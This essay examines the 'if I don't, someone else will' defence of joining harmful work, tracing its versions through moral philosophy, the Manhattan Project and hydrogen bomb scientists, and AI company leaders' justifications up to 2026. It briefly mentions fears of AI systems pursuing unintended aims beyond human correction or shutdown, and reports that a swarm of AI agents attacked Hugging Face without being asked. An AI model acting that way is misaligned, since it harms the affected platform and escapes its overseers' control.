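# The "someone else will build it" argument and moral responsibility for taking part

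## The argument and its three versions

People often defend taking part in work they would rather nobody did by saying, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Suppose a government laboratory offers a chemist a post developing nerve agents. The chemist thinks the world would be better off without the research. But if the chemist turns the post down, an equally able applicant will take it, and the laboratory will make the same weapons on the same schedule. The chemist accepts, reasoning that refusing would change nothing.

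In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the authorised Polish translation of his 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) begins with a scientist in this position and grants that the scientist's prediction is true. He then points out that somebody will always take a job as a hired killer, or as chief torturer for a police force, so a defence that works for the scientist seems to work for them as well. Most people would not take the defence seriously in those cases, but Glover finds it hard to refute, above all for anyone who thinks that moral decisions should depend on their consequences.

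People, firms and states all use the argument. The physicists Joseph Rotblat and Hans Bethe each weighed some form of it over nuclear weapons, and several AI companies have offered a version of it as a reason for building systems they consider dangerous. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then British prime minister, as saying in July 2002 that if Britain closed down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". The kind of agent matters because a chemist who refuses leaves one post empty, while a firm withdraws a whole team and a state can forbid the work to every firm on its territory. A state is also harder to replace than a chemist, whose laboratory can usually find another.

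Some AI developers, and many of their critics, think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They mainly fear that systems better than people at planning and research may pursue unintended aims when nobody can correct them or switch them off. They also fear that a person or government could use such systems to make weapons of mass destruction or seize power.

### The argument step by step

In the mouth of the person taking part, the argument runs:

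1. If I abstain, another will build the same thing, as soon and as dangerously, or more so. (This is the factual premise.)
2. So my taking part makes no outcome worse.
3. An act which makes no outcome worse is not wrong on account of that outcome. (This is the moral premise.)
4. So my taking part is not wrong on account of what I help to build.

Abstaining means declining to take part by refusing, quitting or pausing. A state can also abstain by prohibiting the work. The replacement is whoever would do the work instead.

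The factual premise requires more than the everyday phrase "someone else will" suggests. Another chemist would have to finish the work about as soon, because if the replacement needs an extra year, a war may end or governments may sign a treaty in that year. The premise also assumes that there is only one place to fill. If the laboratory can afford every chemist it finds, a chemist who accepts adds to the other applicant's work rather than taking that applicant's place.

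Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone. Glover argues that even if somebody else would do the job, accepting it may still have worse total consequences than declining. A chemist who declines can look for more useful research, which the other applicant might not bother to do. Colleagues who respect the chemist may think better of weapons work once the chemist has joined it. A refusal on principle may turn them slightly against it, whereas a disappointed applicant would only complain about the job market. These side effects might instead favour accepting for another scientist Glover describes, who has no standing among colleagues, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work.

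The moral premise gets its appeal from judging an act against its alternatives. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends act-utilitarianism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the total goodness or badness of its consequences. A utilitarian of this kind chooses between two acts by comparing their total consequences, so a harm that would happen either way drops out of the comparison. Butterflies and Wheels overlooks this when it claims that an act with a bad consequence is simply wrong, and that even consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, therefore cannot support the defence. The chemist's defence is hardest for consequentialists to dismiss. Anyone who rejects step 3 has to name something other than a difference in outcome that can make an act wrong.

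The conclusion in step 4 is narrow. It would not release the chemist from an earlier promise never to work on weapons, and it gives the chemist no reason to accept the post, because the salary is the reason to do that. Butterflies and Wheels notes that people mostly use the defence when they would gain by the act or lose by refusing. The defence can still be sound, but this is a good reason to check its factual premise carefully.

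### Three versions

The four steps set out the no-difference version: the claim that the thing will exist either way, so my taking part makes nothing worse.

The better-hands version is that someone will build it anyway, so it is better that careful people do. A chemist who relies on it believes that refusing would make a difference, because the replacement would do more harm. In Bernard Williams's well-known example, George's rival for a weapons post has more zeal for the work. Glover imagines a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible without getting dismissed, so that the research achieves less. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives the real case of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

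This version requires premises that the no-difference version does not. The participant must be more careful than the replacement and have enough control to act on that care. Schindler had such control because he ran his factories, while a junior chemist following a supervisor's plan has much less. Taking part must also keep the less careful party out, or at least restrain them. That is plausible when there is a single post to fill, but much less so when a careful company enters a market, because a careless competitor may carry on alongside it. If these premises hold, this version gives the participant a positive reason to join, not just permission.

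The claims "nothing would change without me" and "things are safer with me" contradict each other unless they are about different outcomes. For instance, a weapon might be built either way, while the number of accidents depends on who builds it.

According to the counterweight version, we need the weapon because an adversary will have it and we must be able to deter or balance them. The other builder is an opponent, not a replacement, so the argument could hold even if nobody else at home would take the chemist's post. The adversary builds whether or not we do, so our taking part adds a second arsenal, and anyone making the argument has to claim that two are better than one. Glover gives the example of a state in a balance of terror that disarms because it would be good if every state did. If no other state follows, it may be destroyed. The counterweight version therefore depends on the prediction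 that our having the weapon will restrain the adversary and not merely spur them to build faster.

### Difference, cause and risk

The counterfactual difference my act makes is the gap between what happens if I act and what would have happened if I hadn't. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. If the person hired in her place would save nine, she makes a difference of 10 − 9 = 1 life a week. The same subtraction applies to harmful work. Suppose the chemist's weapons would kill 100 people. If a replacement's weapons would also kill 100, the difference is zero. If they would kill 120, the chemist's taking part means 20 fewer deaths. If there is only a 90 per cent chance that a replacement comes and kills 100, the expected number of deaths without the chemist is 90, so taking part adds ten expected deaths.

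A person can cause a result without making a difference to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains this through the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who started from the idea that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. This idea alone does not account for pre-emption, in which one act causes a result that a second, waiting cause would otherwise have produced. In one example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The first assassin plainly killed the dictator, even though his death did not depend on her, since the second would have shot. Lewis answered that a chain of dependence connects the death to the first assassin but not to the second. The bullet in flight depends on her having taken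 aim, and the death depends on the bullet in flight, because by then the second assassin has stood down.

The chemist's case has the same structure, with the other applicant in the place of the assassin who does not shoot. So even if the factual premise is true and the other applicant would have made the weapon, the chemist who makes it is still one of the causes of what it does.

In overdetermination, several acts together bring about a result that fewer of them would have been enough to produce. For example, several assassins, none of them a backup, shoot the dictator at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have killed him.

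Total risk is the probability of catastrophe, whoever causes it. If a laboratory with a 2 per cent chance of starting a pandemic closes and its work moves to another with the same chance, total risk does not change.

### Complicity and integrity

Even where total risk stays the same, complicity and integrity may give someone a reason not to take part. Complicity is responsibility for joining or assisting a wrong that others do. For example, a driver who knowingly takes robbers to a bank is complicit in the robbery. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes the philosopher Christopher Kutz's principle that people who intentionally join in a wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. On this principle, the driver is accountable even if another driver was available.

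Integrity here means acting in keeping with one's deepest commitments and taking special responsibility for one's own acts. A pacifist shows integrity by refusing to fill shells even though the next person in the queue will fill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* reviews several competing accounts. On one of them, which it associates with Williams, integrity is holding to the commitments that people regard as what their life is fundamentally about. The second half of the definition used here also echoes Williams, who connects integrity with the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

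### Arguments that resemble it

People who say "my share is too small to matter" concede that they do some harm. Glover's example is a person who leaves a heater on during a power shortage and so lengthens the cut for everyone by perhaps a hundredth of a second. He replies with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel some guilt, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers' bowls, which hold 100 beans each. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has taken enough from any one of them to notice. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. This reply does not apply to the chemist, because the weapons programme would continue unchanged without him, whereas each bandit who stayed at home would leave the villagers 100 more beans.

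Glover also distinguishes the argument "someone else will" from "one person changes nothing". A voter whose candidate is sure to win changes nothing by voting, but nobody would cast that vote in the voter's place.

The excuse "I was ordered to" rests on authority or on fear of punishment, so a soldier can plead it even if no one else could have carried out the order.

Those who say "the technology is good" disagree with the chemist, who admits that it would be better if nobody did the work. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases at little risk has a reason to build it even if no one else would. Developers often give this reason together with "others will build it anyway", but they need the second reason only if the benefits don't outweigh the dangers.

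### Wrongness, blame and amends

The numbered argument addresses only whether an act is wrong. Whether the agent is to blame for it and whether the agent must make amends are separate questions. In *What is an excuse* (2018), the philosopher Erin Kelly proposes that wrongness and blame are judged by different criteria, so a person can act wrongly without being to blame. Examples might include a chemist whose employer lied about the purpose of the research, or one who worked under threat. Butterflies and Wheels accepts that a threat softens the judgement on people who commit atrocities, but not that it makes what they did right.

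The conclusion of the numbered argument is that the act was not wrong, so the argument is a justification, although people often call "someone else will" an excuse. A speaker may mean something weaker, such as "anyone in my position would have done it, so don't be hard on me", which is a plea for less blame and can succeed even if the factual premise is false.

Butterflies and Wheels tests the defence on a group of young men who come across an old man on his own. One of them is determined to rob the old man, and the others cannot talk him out of it. If one of the others commits the robbery instead, he is surely not blameless, but that does not show which premise of the argument is wrong. The robber may have done wrong by using force on the old man, whatever would have happened otherwise, and step 4 does not rule that out.

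Judgements of people can also mislead in the other direction. Glover observes that we often admire people who refuse to take part in something bad, and too easily conclude that they chose rightly. A refusal may show honesty and a horror of killing but still leave other people worse off.

People can owe amends even when nobody did wrong. A driver who swerves into a garden wall to avoid a child has done the right thing but still owes the owner for the wall. Similarly, a manager who takes over a harmful business to keep it from a worse owner may be justified but still owe something to the people it harms, especially if the manager has profited from it.

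## How atomic bomb scientists used the argument

The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons had to guess what Germany and the Soviet Union would do, and several later wrote down their reasoning. Historians can now compare many of those guesses with what happened.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He told his story in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. The US National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints part of it as *Rotblat Account*. He said more about his early doubts in a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, the museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*.

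In March 1939 Rotblat found that a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, so he saw at once that a bomb might be possible, but he put the idea aside. It kept troubling him, partly because he had read a German article that mentioned military uses. That August he took his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein found no error in the calculations. He would not tell Rotblat what to do, but said he would not do the work himself. Rotblat returned to Liverpool just before the war began. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and he went to Chadwick with a plan for research on a bomb.

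Rotblat used the counterweight version of the argument. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a passage of his essay in which he recalls convincing himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use it, even against Germany.

In January 1944 he joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons for the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme. He lodged with the Chadwicks, and one evening in March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day on the Eastern Front.

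In the essay, Rotblat vouches only for the meaning of Groves's remark, and its wording varies between sources. In the interview, he says Groves described this as one purpose of the project, but OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Energy Department history, gives "the whole purpose". The difference matters because a project with two purposes could still have been meant to deter Germany. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he stayed on the project for most of that year.

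By then Rotblat also doubted that Germany could build a bomb. Los Alamos had shown him how much money, labour and industry the work took, and Germany was losing a war. He stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage reproduced in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). Then Chadwick told him that, according to Allied intelligence, Germany was not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. He dated the conversation with Chadwick to October 1944 and kept to that date when Sherwin questioned it, though OSTI gives November.

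Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the details were false, and they let him leave on condition that he told nobody why. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. However, the historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Andrew Brown's biography of Rotblat discusses other factors that may have contributed to his decision.

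Rotblat's justification, that the bomb would deter a German one, held only while Germany might get one. Once he believed that it would not, he had no reason left to be at Los Alamos. A physicist who relies on the no-difference version, "they will finish it whether I stay or not", can go on thinking so after the enemy has given up, because the people who would finish the bomb are his own colleagues. In Rotblat's case the thought would have been correct. The project continued without him, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August.

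A condition like Rotblat's is also easy to renew by substituting a new adversary. Groves had already replaced Germany with the Soviet Union. Rotblat did not do the same. His talks at Los Alamos with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West, had given him a reason not to.

Rotblat gave several reasons why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave the project as he had. The one he heard most often was curiosity about whether the first test would confirm their calculations. Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He adds that scientists with these reasons were a minority, and that most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. This account is Rotblat's alone, reconstructed from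 conversations before he resigned and long afterwards.

"Someone else will build it" does not appear on Rotblat's list of his colleagues' reasons for staying. The counterweight version of the argument could not have applied to Japan, because, as Rotblat told Makhijani, the scientists never worried about a Japanese bomb. Colleagues who stayed to save American lives wanted the bomb to be used, so their case did not depend on anyone else building one.

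Rotblat later rejected his 1939 reasoning as well. He thought that Hitler, in his bunker, would probably have ordered the destruction of London whatever the retaliation. But he would not promise to behave differently if a similar situation arose, writing, "I am not sure even about myself."

### What the Allies knew about Germany

Germany had given up on building a bomb about two years before Rotblat heard that it had. According to Wellerstein, the Germans decided in 1942 that a bomb would take an immense effort they could hardly spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued a modest programme of reactor research. At about the same time, the Americans moved from research to production, and their fear of a German bomb reached its peak.

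In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb research at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no access to intelligence from Germany. He assumed correctly that German scientists were as able and well informed as his own, but he also expected them to reach the same decision, which they did not. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, though it also helped Compton, who wanted the American work to go faster.

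By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. They could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, all too easily, and they saw no sign of industrial plant on the necessary scale. They told the Americans, but Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat the conclusion as final while reports kept arriving that Germany had enough raw material. In February Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that the country was probably in a race, but when he briefed some of them again in June he spoke of the race in the past tense.

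In November Samuel Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He was the scientific head of Alsos, a mission that followed the invading armies to seize German laboratories, papers and scientists. Groves does not seem to have fully accepted Goudsmit's conclusion until the spring of 1945.

Some writers put the discovery much earlier or later. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that the British had the decisive evidence by the summer of 1942, when an informant at a Norwegian plant reported that its heavy water, a material for reactors, was going to only two German addresses, at least one of them purely academic. Preston (2017) says the Allies did not learn that there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. The two addresses are weak evidence for the 1942 date, because they would not rule out a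 bomb project that used other materials. Wellerstein's view that confidence grew in stages from late 1943 fits the documents better. It also makes Rotblat's date plausible, since Chadwick could have known in October 1944 what British intelligence had concluded months before.

Historians still disagree about how far the Germans got toward a bomb. Rainer Karlsch has argued that they got much further than most accounts allow. Wellerstein is not convinced, but he thinks the documents Karlsch found show that the Alsos mission missed things.

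The prediction behind the counterweight version was therefore false from 1942, though a scientist without access to intelligence could reasonably have believed it for another year or two. Groves wanted near-proof that Germany had no bomb project, which intelligence can rarely provide. By his standard, the justification was very unlikely to lapse before Germany fell.

### Those who refused from the start

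Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch were the first to explain how the uranium nucleus splits. She had escaped from Nazi Germany and was living in Sweden when she was invited to join the work at Los Alamos. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* dates the invitation to 1943, and the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1942.

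Franco Rasetti had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome on the slow-neutron experiments that made reactors and the bomb possible. In September 1942, according to uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, he turned down a prominent, very well-paid post on a secret project. Refusing was riskier for him because he was an Italian in Canada, and so officially an enemy alien. He gave up neutron research and became an authority on trilobites, a group of extinct sea creatures.

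Max Born, who had fled Germany in 1933, refused to join the British project. According to Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*, he longed to see the Nazi regime destroyed, but not by killing ordinary people in their homes.

None of these refusals depended on a forecast about Germany, so news from Germany could not have undermined them. They were more a matter of integrity than of calculating results. Rasetti accepted something like the argument's factual premise. He said it would have been better never to start the experiments, "but it is impossible to stop the research." He refused anyway and never regretted it, though he still felt guilty about his earlier discoveries.

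In light of Rotblat's fears in 1939, these three physicists' refusal was dangerous. If every Allied physicist had refused and Germany had continued, only Hitler would have had the bomb. But Germany gave up, and the Allies found enough other physicists.

### The hydrogen bomb report of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had pressed for a hydrogen bomb since the war, then called for a full-scale effort to build one. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy forms of hydrogen. Adding more fuel makes the explosion larger, with no fixed limit. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to go ahead. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

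The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. No member endorsed giving that effort high priority. Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex stating that nobody should ever produce such a bomb because it might become a weapon of genocide.

The six also addressed the counterweight version of the argument. They granted that the Soviets might succeed in building a hydrogen bomb, but replied that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". They also argued that America didn't need a hydrogen bomb to retaliate, because its large stock of atomic bombs could strike back with comparable effect. The committee offered no evidence that an American hydrogen bomb would fail to discourage the Soviets, but the existing stockpile supported its claim about retaliation.

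The majority also doubted that the Soviets were certain to have the weapon within ten years. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear device, one that uses fusion, in August 1953, less than four years later. The majority's forecast was poor, but their point about retaliation did not depend on it.

In a separate statement, Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to tell the world that starting its development would be wrong on fundamental ethical principles. Their language was stronger than the majority's, but their policy was less absolute. The majority wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. Fermi and Rabi would have made that commitment depend on how the Soviet government responded to a proposal that both sides renounce it. They suggested a pledge open to all nations and expected that other countries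 could detect a test if anyone broke it. Like the majority, they relied on atomic bombs for retaliation. They tried to prevent a Soviet hydrogen bomb by agreement rather than treating it as inevitable.

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed in January 1950. Teller recalled on Web of Stories that he tried to recruit Fermi, who refused and said he hoped the bomb would not work. But that summer Fermi helped with calculations that exposed new difficulties in Teller's design.

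### Hans Bethe: "somebody else would"

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, published in April 1950, he accepted only one reason for building the weapon, which was to deter the Soviets from using theirs. He also repeated a call by twelve physicists for the United States to pledge not to use it first. Bethe warned Americans against treating Soviet decisions as independent of their own. He argued that the American decision to build the bomb had shown that the United States thought it feasible, which might have led the Soviets to decide to build one too.

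Within months Bethe was working on the hydrogen bomb himself. At the 1954 hearing over Oppenheimer's security clearance, he testified that his main motive in the summer of 1950 was the hope of proving that such a bomb was impossible, which he said would have made America safer than any weapon could (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). This reason is not a version of "someone else will build it", because a proof of impossibility would have stopped both sides.

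In the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe now felt that the United States should "have that first and as soon as possible". This is the counterweight version of the argument, with the added aim of building the weapon before a rival does. As Garwin and Gottfried put it in *Hans in War and Peace* (2005), one had to assume that the Soviets would find the same method. Bethe went on to lead the theoretical work.

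Bethe gave a different reason in 1968. Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* quotes the no-difference version of the argument from a *New York Times Magazine* profile of him: "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." In the Arms Control Association's fuller quotation, he adds the better-hands version, saying that he might still have some influence if he stayed around Los Alamos. He hoped to affect what the government did about the bomb. He said the reasoning had seemed logical, and added, "But sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist."

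Bethe's 1954 account is closer to the events than his 1968 remark, which came about 17 years after them. But in 1954 he was testifying in defense of a friend accused of delaying the hydrogen bomb, so he had reason to stress national security. He may well have held all these reasons, at different times or together.

By 1983 he no longer thought the no-difference version justified anything, though he still believed its factual premise, that refusing would not stop the work. When someone asked whether a scientist may join immoral research because others will do it anyway, he replied, "No, but that is just to save my own soul," and said that his refusal "does not save the world".

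During the Cold War he also opposed a collective refusal by scientists because, Briggle reports, it would set them up as a political body answerable only to itself. In 1995, when he thought the political situation had changed, he called on scientists in all countries to stop developing nuclear weapons. His worry that others would replace a lone refuser doesn't apply to this appeal, since it is addressed to the replacements too.

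### Would someone else have done it?

Bethe's history of the hydrogen bomb project shows that Los Alamos could replace Teller more easily as a manager of calculations than as an inventor. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, Bethe (1989) describes how Teller refused in September 1951 to direct the theoretical design for the first full test, and left. The laboratory still held the test on schedule in November 1952, and it succeeded. But Bethe thought nobody could have planned or foreseen the idea behind the design, which he called a stroke of genius in his testimony.

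An earlier refusal, in 1944, was unrelated to conscience. Teller declined to lead the detailed calculations for the implosion bomb, which squeezes its nuclear core with conventional explosives. Partly because of this, Los Alamos brought in physicists from the British team. One of these replacements, Klaus Fuchs, worked very hard on the problem, but he was also a spy who helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb.

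Estimates of how much Fuchs helped the Soviet Union differ. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* reports that, even on conservative estimates, he alone saved it two years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) wrote that all the spies together saved about two years, "according to some estimates". MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says historians put the figure at one to two years. By these figures, the Soviets would have tested their first bomb in 1950 or 1951 without espionage.

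Two findings complicate the estimates. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb laboratory, told the historian Richard Rhodes that the Soviets chose the stolen design over their own only in 1948, once they had done enough work to be certain that it was not disinformation. Rhodes recounted this to Bethe in a conversation that the Nuclear Museum publishes. If the Soviets had to check so much themselves, the theft saved them less. On the other hand, The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes have identified another spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, so the older estimates were based on incomplete knowledge of what Moscow received.

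Bethe's judgement in 1950 still seems sound. He thought that Fuchs must have resolved many doubts for the Soviets and spared them a lot of futile work, but that building a bomb also takes capable scientists, a large industry and a determined government. He wrote that Spain could probably have done nothing with the same information.

All these figures estimate the time that spying saved a country already building a bomb. They don't show how fast the Soviets would have built one without an American bomb to copy or fear, and without Hiroshima to prove that a bomb would work. American forecasts were little help. Compton had feared German bombs in 1943, but none ever came. According to MiGFlug, in 1949, a few weeks before the Soviets tested a bomb, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for one.

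Sources disagree about whether the American hydrogen bomb led to the Soviet one. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1994 that the Soviet Union built its bomb after hearing of Teller's project. But the physicist Herbert York wrote in his 1988 introduction to Bethe's essay that the Soviet thermonuclear programme had begun by 1949, before Truman's decision. The decision may still have sped up the programme, as Bethe had suspected. Garwin and Gottfried add that, according to the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, the Soviet government would never have considered a ban.

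So a Soviet hydrogen bomb was probably coming whatever the Americans did, though perhaps not as soon. Bethe acknowledged in 1954 that the Soviets might have refused an agreement. He still thought one had been worth proposing, because a refusal would have done much to persuade reluctant American scientists to join the work.

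## How AI developers use the argument

Unlike Rotblat and Bethe, who worried about what a foreign government would build, the founders of the leading AI companies have worried at least as much about one another. Since 2015 they have mostly used the better-hands version of the argument and have used the other two versions to support it.

### From Altman's email to Anthropic

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk to say that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. By the end of the year they and several others had founded OpenAI,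 which now makes ChatGPT. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of a later lawsuit between the two men.

The one reason Altman gave for preferring a new developer to Google was that a nonprofit would hold the technology for the whole world. He did not discuss whether a second project would make Google work faster.

In September 2017 OpenAI's founders argued over who should control the company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that its goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, might create one. But they objected that the structure they were negotiating would let Musk create one too, even though he said he did not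 want control. Their objection applies generally to the better-hands version of the argument, which says it is better for us to build the technology than for someone worse to build it. Good intentions at the start do not settle who will control the technology once it exists.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came out of a later split at OpenAI. According to Lawfare, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people with such fears would build AI. The company expected rapid progress and thought it had to prepare for that, even if it might have preferred a slower pace. It argued that some of the worst safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers who keep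 away from the most advanced ("frontier") models would therefore make much slower progress on the problems that matter. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies focused on safety at the frontier.

This is the better-hands version again, though the point about research supports only part of the bet. Researchers need access to large models, which another developer could in principle give them. Anthropic also admitted that research meant to make AI safer might speed up the development of dangerous technology. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between it and public systems had narrowed.

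OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. All three companies now build frontier models, so each attempt to put AI in better hands has added a competitor without replacing the company its founders distrusted.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, used the no-difference version in May 2023. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reports that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Hinton was reflecting on work he had already done, not using the argument to decide what to do. He also does not seem to have given it much weight, since he called it an excuse and still regretted the work.

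### Amodei's case in 2026

Amodei has set out the argument at greater length than any other head of an AI company. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". This slightly weakens the factual premise, because "nearly" allows for some delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from November in which he roughly estimates that delay. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

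He was not alone in thinking that one company could not slow down by itself. Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind expressed similar concerns early in 2026, and that both men thought slowing down would require action by regulators.

Amodei then argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. This is the counterweight version of the argument, and it needs its own evidence, since a government in Beijing may respond to a pause quite differently from a rival company in California. Amodei also wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips to slow them down, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could "spend" on building more carefully. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, still read the essay as a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless.

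By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but adds that building it too fast is reckless. He changed his mind about the pace because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

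The second and third proposals are in tension with the January essay. Its premise that "others will do so nearly as fast" describes companies that decide separately. If companies can agree on a pace, they partly control whether that premise is true. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk, whose SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favourably. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but says that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and he doubts that the industry can police itself.

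Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, gives the fullest statement of why Anthropic takes part. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Many actors can build powerful AI.
2. The danger is not a fixed roll of the dice. It depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add, how well they can see what a model is doing and whether they will hold it back.
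3. A careful company can pull the others upward. They can adopt safety techniques that it publishes, and they have to match its practices to attract staff and customers.
4. So total risk is lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

Amodei calls the third step the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

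Unlike Schindler, Anthropic has competitors that keep operating alongside it, so making its own models safer would not be enough if its presence made their models more dangerous. Step 3 is supposed to address this problem.

Some evidence supports step 3. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed. But a company can copy a framework without becoming much safer, and one company's example can also lead others to lower their standards. When Anthropic weakened its policy in 2026, Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs.

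Step 4 does not follow from the first three, because the company may raise risk in other ways. Amodei acknowledges the most important one when he says that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose the other companies would together run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist. If its example lowers that to 8 per cent, but its own models add one percentage point and the faster race adds two, the total is about 11 per cent and the world would have been slightly safer without Anthropic. If the faster race adds only half a point, the total is about 9.5 per cent and Amodei is right that Anthropic reduces risk. Nobody has measured these quantities. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy, and mentions that the company has repeatedly given up revenue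 or parts of its lead. Those sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity but little evidence of the net effect on risk.

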